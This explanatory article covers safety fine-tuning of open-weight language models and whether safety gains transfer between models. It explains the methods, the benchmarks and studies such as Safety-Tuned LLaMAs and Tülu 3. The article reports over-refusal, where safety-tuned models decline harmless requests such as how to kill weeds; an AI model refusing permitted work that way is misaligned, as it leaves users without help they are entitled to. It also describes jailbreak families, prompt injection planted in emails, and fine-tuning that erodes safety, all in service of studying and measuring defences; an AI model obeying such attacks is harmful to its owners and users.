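# Safety fine-tuning of open language models and the transfer of safety gains between models

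## Safety fine-tuning and what it means for a gain to transfer

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. The large AI laboratories do this to their own models before release. Outside researchers do it to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and retrain.

An open-weight model's safety has to come from the weights themselves. A company that serves a closed model over the internet can also filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers cannot rely on these controls after an open release. Users can switch off any filter that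 comes with the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Safety training is only a partial defence, because later fine-tuning can weaken it.

There are millions of open models, and a research group can try a safety method on perhaps three or four of them, so it matters a great deal whether a gain on one model carries over to others. This is usually called "transfer", a word people use for at least three separate claims: that a training recipe works again on a different model, that a behaviour passes from one model into another, and that a safety measurement on one model predicts the result on another. Each claim needs its own kind of experiment because of how these models are made.

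### From raw text to an assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The institute released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights, which makes Olmo 3 "fully open". Many developers of open-weight models release little beyond the weights.

The process starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of denser material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the size of the model. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but little in its training so far has taught it to act as an assistant, and it does not consistently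 refuse harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, compared with 3.0% for a version further trained on example answers.

Post-training is all the training that follows the creation of the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe with these three stages, applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Its reinforcement learning stage rewards the model only when a checker confirms the answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. Harmful requests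 have no correct answer to check against, and the safety data goes into the two earlier stages. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in the SFT set, or about 12%, concern safety or other requests that the model should not fulfil.

Almost all the expense of building a model comes before safety fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Few outsiders can afford that, so most start from someone else's base model or finished assistant.

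### Who retrains open models

Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main website for sharing open models, counted more than 2 million public models there by the end of 2025. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's next survey, reports more than 3 million by the end of November 2026. Large companies upload many of these, but developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Individuals and small collectives adapt models to a language or task, or compress them to run on cheaper hardware.

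*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged with a third model. Copying only the architecture or the code does not qualify. Models can be derived from one another over many generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models and reports that related models resemble one another more than unrelated ones do. The traits it compares are things like licences, supported languages and documentation, so this finding does not show whether related models refuse the same requests.

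The raw counts can mislead, because about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) therefore leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer, as well as copies that merely repackage a model for home computers. On this stricter count, Alibaba's Qwen family was the parent of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, while Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. A safety recipe developed on Llama in 2023 is therefore of limited use today unless it also works on Qwen. And if safe behaviour passes down through weights, how safely Qwen behaves matters for the more than 170,000 derivatives that 凤凰网 reports.

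### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, the training set pairs each prompt with an answer the model should learn to reproduce. In safety training, the prompt might be a request for help with a burglary, and the answer might be a short refusal with a reason.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The model gives each token in an example answer a probability, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all the example answers. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.693 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.105, so reducing the loss makes the example answers more probable.

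The model learns to imitate every example, so nothing in the data marks an answer as bad. If it sees many refusals, it may pick up the wrong rule, such as refusing any prompt that mentions killing. The loss corrects this only if the data also include harmless prompts that mention killing, paired with proper answers.

### Preference tuning and the DPO loss

Preference tuning adds a contrast between better and worse answers. Each training item contains a prompt and two answers, with a label marking the better one. The better answer can be a refusal when the request is harmful, or a compliant reply when the request sounds alarming but is harmless.

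The older method first uses such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to give preferred answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. This works, but it is complex and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shortcut, now usually called DPO.

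Their argument runs as follows. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can read this equation backwards. Given the best model, the score of an answer must equal a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now, under the standard model of preferences (the Bradley–Terry model), the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. No separate reward model is left in the problem, and one can train the language model on the pairs directly with this loss:

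$$
L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)
$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of such triples and $|\mathcal{D}|$ their number, so the loss is an average over the set.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its weights.
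- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was after SFT.
- $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the shift in the log-probability of answer $y$ relative to the reference model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural ones.

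This example uses a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$. The model starts out identical to the reference, so both shifts are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the margin inside the brackets becomes $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss falls to about 0.474. If the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is a harmful reply, the refusal is now about seven times as probable as before, and the harmful reply about a twentieth as probable.

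The pair also now has less effect on the weights. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence scales with $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.378 here and was 0.5 at the start, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. When they removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. With a higher $\beta$, a smaller shift lowers the loss by the same amount. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same movement would already have reduced the loss to 0.079, and the pair would do little to push the model further from the reference.

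The formula uses only the gap between the two answers. If the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 6, the loss would still be 0.474. DPO therefore teaches a model to favour the refusal over this particular harmful reply, but it does not guarantee that the refusal becomes more likely. The probability may have gone to some other answer that is in neither column of the data.

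### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Many outside groups therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. Because $B$ starts as all zeros, the model at first behaves exactly as before. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a "rank" (the thin dimension) of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original's 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes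 to 35 megabytes. Users can share this small file, called an adapter, separately or add it permanently to the weights. An adapter corrects one particular set of weights, so getting the same effect in an unrelated model normally requires training a new one.

### How researchers score safety

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. The requests may be plain, or they may be jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get the model to comply. The rate depends heavily on which kind is used, so it means little without a description of the attacks. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 82.8% of the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of mostly plain harmful requests, but 45.0% when the testers wrapped requests from the same benchmark in a well-known family of jailbreaks.

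A related measure is the refusal rate on harmful requests. The two measures need not add up to 100%, because a model can also ramble or change the subject, neither refusing the request nor helping with it.

Neither number reveals what the model does with harmless requests. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Here are three imaginary models, each facing 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar:

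| Imaginary model | Attack success rate | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Over-refusal on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly tells them apart | 4% | 93% | 5% |

The model that refuses everything has perfect scores for attack success rate and refusal rate, but it is useless. A reader who looked only at those two columns would prefer it to the model in the bottom row.

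A model can also score well on published safety averages by refusing everything. Lambert and colleagues average six safety benchmarks, and on four of them a refusal is always the right answer. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe lookalikes, so blanket refusal would earn 44% there. WildJailbreakTest has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so blanket refusal would earn 90% if the prompts are pooled or 50% if the two groups are averaged. A model that refused everything would therefore average between 82 and 89 across the six benchmarks. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scores 85.5, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 75.2. The safety average alone cannot rule out that Tülu 3 refuses indiscriminately, but there is no reason to suspect this, because it gets 93.3% on XSTest and does well on tests of coding and conversation that a model cannot pass by refusing.

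Researchers also have to decide whether each answer is a refusal. Because there are thousands of answers per model, they use a judge model to label each one as safe, unsafe or refusing. Lambert and colleagues used one named WildGuard throughout. Judge models also make errors. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4 and found that it often rated helpful answers as harmful. They also used OpenAI's moderation service, but acknowledged a bias because an OpenAI model had written the safety answers in their training data. As a check, two of them compared samples of answers by hand without knowing which model had produced each one. Two papers that use different prompts or judges can report quite different percentages for the same model without either being wrong.

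### Three meanings of transfer

A recipe transfers when applying the same data or method to another model gives a similar gain. For example, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, which comes from a different developer, on the same mixtures of ordinary and safety examples. They trained each model separately, with nothing passed between them. The results were very similar on all three, and a few hundred safety examples were enough to help.

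A behaviour transfers when a trait of one model appears in another that received its outputs or weights. The same paper mentions that several early open models acquired some of ChatGPT's guardrails, though nobody planned this as a safety measure. The models learned to converse from ShareGPT, a large collection of chats with ChatGPT that included its refusals. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation.

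A measurement transfers when a safety result on one model predicts the result on another, even if no training takes place. On the six-benchmark average of Lambert and colleagues, the small model's score was a good predictor of the large model's score for Llama but not for Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.2, and the Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 76.5. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 75.0, almost the same as the small Llama, but the Qwen with 72 billion parameters scored 87.0. Although the two Llama averages were close, the larger model did much better on one set of jailbreaks (80.0 against 45.0) and worse on another (59.2 against 65.6).

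The experiments do not support treating the transfer of a recipe, a behaviour or a measurement as evidence for the other two, because each is tested with a different design that leaves the others untested. To test whether a recipe transfers, researchers keep the data fixed and change the base model. For a behaviour, they keep the student fixed and change or remove the teacher. For a measurement, they write down a prediction based on some models and then test it on others.

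If a recipe halves the attack success rate on every model, it might lower one model's rate from 40% to 20% and another's from 10% to 5%. The recipe transfers perfectly, but the first model's 20% would be four times too high as a forecast of the second model's score. Similar scores don't show that a recipe would transfer, either. The small Llama and the small Qwen had nearly equal scores, but they came from different companies with different training data, so their agreement is no evidence that Meta's safety training would have worked on Qwen's base model.

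Recipe and behaviour are harder to separate because other models now generate so much safety data. In the experiment with LLaMA and Falcon, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safety answers. The result shows that one dataset worked on three base models. Those models may also have learned GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal habits, but because all three had the same teacher, comparing them cannot show how much of the gain came from that teacher. Answers rewritten by hand or by a weaker model might produce the same gain or a much smaller one.

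Someone who downloads a fine-tuned Qwen and relies on the original's safety score assumes two kinds of transfer: that the safe behaviour survived in the weights, and that the original's score therefore still describes the fine-tuned model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe, so the only way to know whether these assumptions hold is to test the downloaded model.

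## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: a few hundred examples added to instruction tuning

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models. Within weeks a Stanford group had made an assistant from it by training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. After such training, LLaMA followed instructions, including harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues, at Stanford and Bocconi University, read 50 of its answers to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

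Outside researchers had little public data for fixing this. Llama 2 and ChatGPT declined many harmful requests, but Meta and OpenAI had not released the data that trained them to do so. Anthropic had published conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from its models, but advised against training assistants on them because many of the replies were harmful or evasive. Bianchi and colleagues therefore made their own safety dataset and varied its size to find out how much safety data a model needs.

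### Making the safety examples

The researchers drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's Red Teaming dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrote each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote a safe answer to each one, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed these answers by hand. In its reply to the burglary request, which is typical, the model apologizes, says that as an AI language model it cannot help with anything illegal, and offers to help with something lawful.

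The researchers then mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the added examples made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of the mixture. They compared the resulting models with one trained on the Alpaca instructions alone.

Training took little compute. The adapters had a rank of 4 and modified two matrices in each layer of LLaMA, so the 7B model had about 2.1 million trainable parameters, or 0.03% of its weights. Each run made four passes through the data on two workstation graphics cards.

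Seven sets of prompts tested the results:

| Test set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 | Instructions to help with crime, discrimination and other harm |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to write hateful claims about groups of people |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Loaded instructions on subjects such as vaccination and immigration |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Harmful requests in the form of questions |
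| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Instructions to justify dangerous everyday advice, with safe counterparts |
| XSTest (early version) | 50 | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
| I-Alpaca | 50 | Ordinary instructions held back from training |

These are plain requests, on average between 8 and 20 words long. The researchers left out jailbreaks because they considered direct requests more common, and they expected skilled attackers to get past their models.

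### How harmfulness changed with the dose

Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Bianchi and colleagues show the scores in bar charts and give only one in the text. LLaMA 7B with 500 safety examples averaged 1.22 on the malicious instructions, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4. This number means little by itself because the scoring model tended to mistake helpfulness for harm. The evidence is the decline in scores as safety examples were added.

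Other measurements are consistent with that decline. OpenAI's moderation service also rated the answers as less harmful when the training set held more safety examples, and the model refused more of the dangerous instructions among the physical safety prompts. The researchers' manual blind comparisons, which covered the models trained with 500 and 2,000 safety examples, also favoured the safety-tuned models on malicious instructions. These checks matter because the scoring model was trained on the same Anthropic collection that supplied the training questions. The researchers argued that this overlap should not affect the result, since the test prompts came from elsewhere.

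The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues trained more versions of LLaMA 7B using the original safety questions instead of the instructions rewritten from them. These models complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the instructions or on an even mix of the two. In a related test, the researchers turned hateful instructions into questions about the model's opinion. Even the LLaMA trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to. So a safety gain can fail to carry over from one phrasing to another, even within a single model.

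### What it cost in capability and over-refusal

Scores on standard tests hardly moved. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, OpenBookQA tests elementary science and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects:

| Model | Safety examples | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 |
| LLaMA 7B | 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 |
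| Falcon 7B | 0 | 74.65 | 32.6 | 79.65 |
| Falcon 7B | 500 | 74.98 | 31.8 | 79.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 2,000 | 75.35 | 32.4 | 79.87 |

At every dose, scores stayed within one point of those of the same model without safety data. But these tests could not have revealed over-refusal, because the testing software compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers, so the model cannot refuse. AlpacaEval lets the model write freely, and it showed no decline on ordinary requests. On 300 of its prompts, ChatGPT preferred LLaMA 7B's answer to that of an older OpenAI model 30.2% of the time without safety data and 33.0% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error.

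On XSTest, however, over-refusal, which the researchers call "exaggerated safety", increased with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B showed it on more than half of the 50 prompts, which include questions such as how to kill weeds. When the researchers compared answers to these prompts by hand, they often preferred those of the model without safety training.

"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" suggests that the data may have contained too few harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. That would explain why the models refused based on keywords, but no run tested this by adding more such prompts to see whether over-refusal fell. The over-refusal rate is also imprecise because it was measured on only 50 prompts, so each one moves it by two percentage points.

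Adding 500 safety examples brought most of the benefit, while further examples kept adding to the drawbacks. The best number to add could be quite different for another model or dataset.

### How far the three models agreed

Adding safety examples lowered harmfulness on all three models, but the evidence is more limited for Falcon 7B and LLaMA 13B. Bianchi and colleagues plotted harmfulness scores for Falcon 7B at every number of safety examples, but for LLaMA 13B only at 0, 100, 500 and 1,500. Both models show the same downward pattern as LLaMA 7B. The study reported over-refusal scores only for LLaMA 7B, and its experiments with questions and instructions also covered only that model. It therefore supports the claim that the reduction in harmfulness transfers between models, but does not establish whether over-refusal, the main side effect, also transfers.

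The models were also a fairly easy test. All three were 2023 base models without safety training, which left much room for improvement, and two belonged to the same family. The researchers said they did not know whether a larger model would need more examples to reach a given level of safety. In later experiments, a wider range of base models was trained on one safety dataset, and the results varied more.

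### Whose refusals the models learned

All three models learned to reproduce GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals word for word, so they probably learned its stock apology as well as its judgement about what to refuse. The count of refusals on the physical safety prompts depended on such phrasing, because an answer counted as a refusal if it began with "No" or "I am sorry".

Two other models that Bianchi and colleagues examined suggest that the source of the training answers matters. MPT-7b-chat's training data included Anthropic's other collection, where the assistant often dodges a harmful request without refusing it. On the malicious instructions it scored 1.65 for harmfulness, somewhat worse than the 1.22 of LLaMA 7B with 500 safety examples. It often replied that it did not understand the question, a common response in its training data. Guanaco was trained on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations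 written mostly by volunteers. It gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50, compared with 44 for LLaMA trained on Alpaca alone. Refusals written by people can apparently help too, although both comparisons are loose because these models differed from the safety-tuned LLaMA in more than their safety data.

Training on text from a closed model does not automatically give an open model guardrails. LLaMA remained unsafe after training on the Alpaca answers, which an OpenAI model wrote. Vicuna, which was trained on the ShareGPT chats, did pick up some guardrails and refuses to explain how to kill someone. The difference is probably that Alpaca consists of general-purpose instructions and contains few refusals to imitate.

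The main experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo as its only teacher, so that model's contribution to the gain remains unknown. Later studies of student and teacher models vary the teacher and find that training data can carry traits not visible in the text.

### Scale AI's training of Nemotron in 2026

Companies now sell this kind of training. Scale AI, which supplies training data, offers it as a service to companies and government agencies (*Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*, 2026). *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, October 2026) presented guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for businesses that run open-weight models. Scale AI tested NVIDIA's Nemotron models on four risks from that guidance and published the results on December 1, 2026.

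Unlike the 2023 work, Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) starts with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Scale AI first applied more supervised fine-tuning, using a dataset from its red team, the staff who write attacks on models. The dataset combines dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, so it has the variety that Bianchi and colleagues thought their own examples lacked. Scale AI then generated synthetic tasks and reasoning examples with open-weight models and continued training with DPO.

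The test was Scale AI's own FORTRESS benchmark, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless lookalikes. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes the dangerous prompts as attacks written by experts on national security and public safety. They are harder than the plain requests of 2023. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean and English successor in the same format, scores each answer against up to seven yes-or-no questions about its harmful content. A risk score of 15 on such a test is therefore not the same as an attack success rate of 15%.

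Lightning has an optional "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking on, the full training reduced the risk score from 25.8 to 15.3, which Scale AI places ahead of many leading closed and open models. With thinking off, the score fell from 56.4 to 38.1. Users who turn thinking off to save time or money therefore get a trained model that is riskier than the original model with thinking on.

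Scale AI also reports that supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the risk score with thinking on from 25.8 to 20.8 and added no refusals of harmless requests. The later stages lowered the score to 15.3, while over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 12.5% of the 500 harmless prompts. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, did not drop. The pattern resembles the one in 2023, when the first gain had almost no downside and a later one came with more over-refusal. But the later stages changed both the data and the training method, so the extra refusals could have come from either.

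To address another risk, Scale AI used reinforcement learning to stop a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from profiling people, for example by guessing which job candidates are foreign-born. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score better than the rest more likely. The test has 260 requests for profiling, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. Bolt declined 8% of the profiling requests before training and 59% afterwards, so it still went along with about two in five. It completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both times. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas absent from the training data, tenant screening and enforcement, which shows that it learned something broader than the training cases. The side effects were small and included slightly more refusals on one test of over-refusal. The training took 27 processor-hours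 and cost about $186.

The remaining results concern risks that the 2023 study did not consider. Attackers can plant instructions in emails or documents to make a model waste tokens and run up its owner's bill. Scale AI reports that, after training, Bolt ignored 93% of such instructions, up from 47%, and cost over 70% less to run in this test. Scale AI also measured overreliance, the risk that people trust an answer too much, but without any training. Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with it off.

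Compared with the 2023 design, this work adds disguised requests, a model that has already been through post-training, and a count of wrongly refused lookalikes alongside the main safety score. However, it does not try the same recipe on a second model, which is the part of the 2023 design that bears on transfer. Scale AI trained Lightning against misuse and Bolt against profiling and wasted tokens, using different data and methods for each. The tenant-screening results show a gain spreading to new subjects within Bolt, but they do not show what the same training would do for a Qwen or a Llama. Scale AI also did not compare different amounts of training data, so a developer cannot tell whether a tenth of it would have done nearly as well. Because Scale AI built both the red-team data and FORTRESS, some of the drop in risk may come from similarities between the two sets of prompts. Testing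 on another organisation's benchmark would show how much.

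## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: preference tuning rebuilt in the open

The sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning comes from closed laboratories. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, for which people compared answers to the same prompt. Outsiders knew the method but lacked the data and couldn't afford to collect so many human comparisons. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the model's post-training data.

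Hugging Face took a cheaper approach with Zephyr in 2023, using DPO and preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model had scored other models' answers. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr and similar open models did well in tests of conversation but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions.

Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) rebuilt the full sequence on a larger scale, with hundreds of thousands of preference pairs and a large amount of safety data. The Allen Institute for AI led both projects and released a copy of each model after every stage, so other researchers can check which stages made a model safer or less safe. Most of the models' safety came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning usually undid some of it.

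### The safety data in Tülu 3

Three datasets supplied the safety examples for supervised fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Prompts used in SFT | Content |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | Plain and disguised harmful requests, with harmless lookalikes |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | Harmful and harmless requests, some from real conversations |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | Requests that a model should not simply carry out, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones |

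Jiang and colleagues made WildJailbreak in 2024 with a method called WildTeaming, which collects ways people have disguised harmful requests to real chatbots and combines them with plain harmful requests to produce new disguised ones. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that the full dataset has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. It includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to prevent over-refusal. Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting prompts of this kind, such as those in CoCoNot, helped keep their models from refusing safe requests.

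To measure what the safety data contributed, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without it. The average over six safety benchmarks dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. For example, the score on a general knowledge test went from 62.1 to 62.0, and on a school maths test from 76.2 to 76.9. The safety data therefore did little to weaken the model's other abilities at this stage.

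Even without the three datasets, the model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2). A model that answered everything would score far lower, so this one must have learned to refuse from somewhere else. It probably learned from the ordinary training data, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of the answers in it and may have declined some requests.

### What the preference pairs rewarded

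For the next stage, Lambert and colleagues adapted the UltraFeedback method. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, answer each prompt. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and one of the lower-rated answers becomes the rejected one. In some pairs, one answer comes from the Tülu model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

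None of the four criteria is harmlessness. Suppose a prompt asks for a phishing email. In this invented example, a polite refusal might get 1 for helpfulness, 1 for instruction following and 5 for each of the other two, an average of 3. A convincing phishing email might get 5, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.5, and DPO would then train the model to favour the email. GPT-4o may in practice mark such an email down, but the criteria do not require it to.

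Safety prompts were also a minority of the preference-tuning data, at about 64,000 of 425,000 (15%), counting those from the three safety datasets. Lambert and colleagues chose the final mixture mainly for its average score on development tests, in which safety was one of twelve scores. A mixture could therefore lose several points on safety and still be chosen if it gained more elsewhere. During preference tuning, the 8B model's score rose from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, and from 31.5 to 42.0 on competition maths.

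Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use a variant of DPO that divides each answer's shift in log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so without this step a long answer can have a much larger shift than a short one. In an early test on UltraFeedback, standard DPO lowered the model's average score from 55.7 to 55.2, while the best run with the variant raised it to 57.3. Shifts per token are small, so both projects set $\beta$ to 5, whereas values around 0.1 are common in standard DPO.

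### Tülu 3's safety scores by stage

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each 8B model handled correctly. Refusing is correct on every prompt except the harmless ones in XSTest and WildJailbreakTest.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
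| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| DoAnythingNow | 45.0 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The losses are largest on jailbreaks. On DoAnythingNow, which wraps requests in one well-known family of jailbreak prompts, the score fell by 26 points between supervised fine-tuning and the final model. The XSTest score rose by about 3 points. XSTest has the largest share of harmless prompts, so a model that refuses less often can score higher on it while scoring lower on the other tests.

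Larger models showed the same drop during DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model's average fell from 94.4 to 89.0 and ended at 88.3, while the 405-billion-parameter model's fell from 87.7 to 85.5, then rose to 86.7. The recipe had a similar side effect at three sizes, although all three base models come from Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

The finished 8B model beats Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all six benchmarks, but the comparison probably overstates Tülu 3's advantage. WildJailbreakTest and WildGuardTest each come from a project that also produced one of Tülu 3's training sets, and the WildGuardTest project also produced WildGuard, the judge model. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests (about 1% of each set), but prompts made by the same method still resemble one another. They also held out some tests to check whether they had tuned their recipe too closely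 to the development tests, but none of these measured safety. The decline from stage to stage is better evidence than the lead over Llama, because all three versions of Tülu 3 were trained on the same safety data and evaluated on the same tests.

### Unsafe answers at each stage of Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues carried much of this safety data over to Olmo 3, which has its own base model. About 90,000 examples from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot remained after filtering. Post-training then split into two branches. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

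Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. Each version answered 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, an industry benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answers gave real help with the request. The researchers also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge model. These are rates of unsafe answers, so lower is better:

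| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

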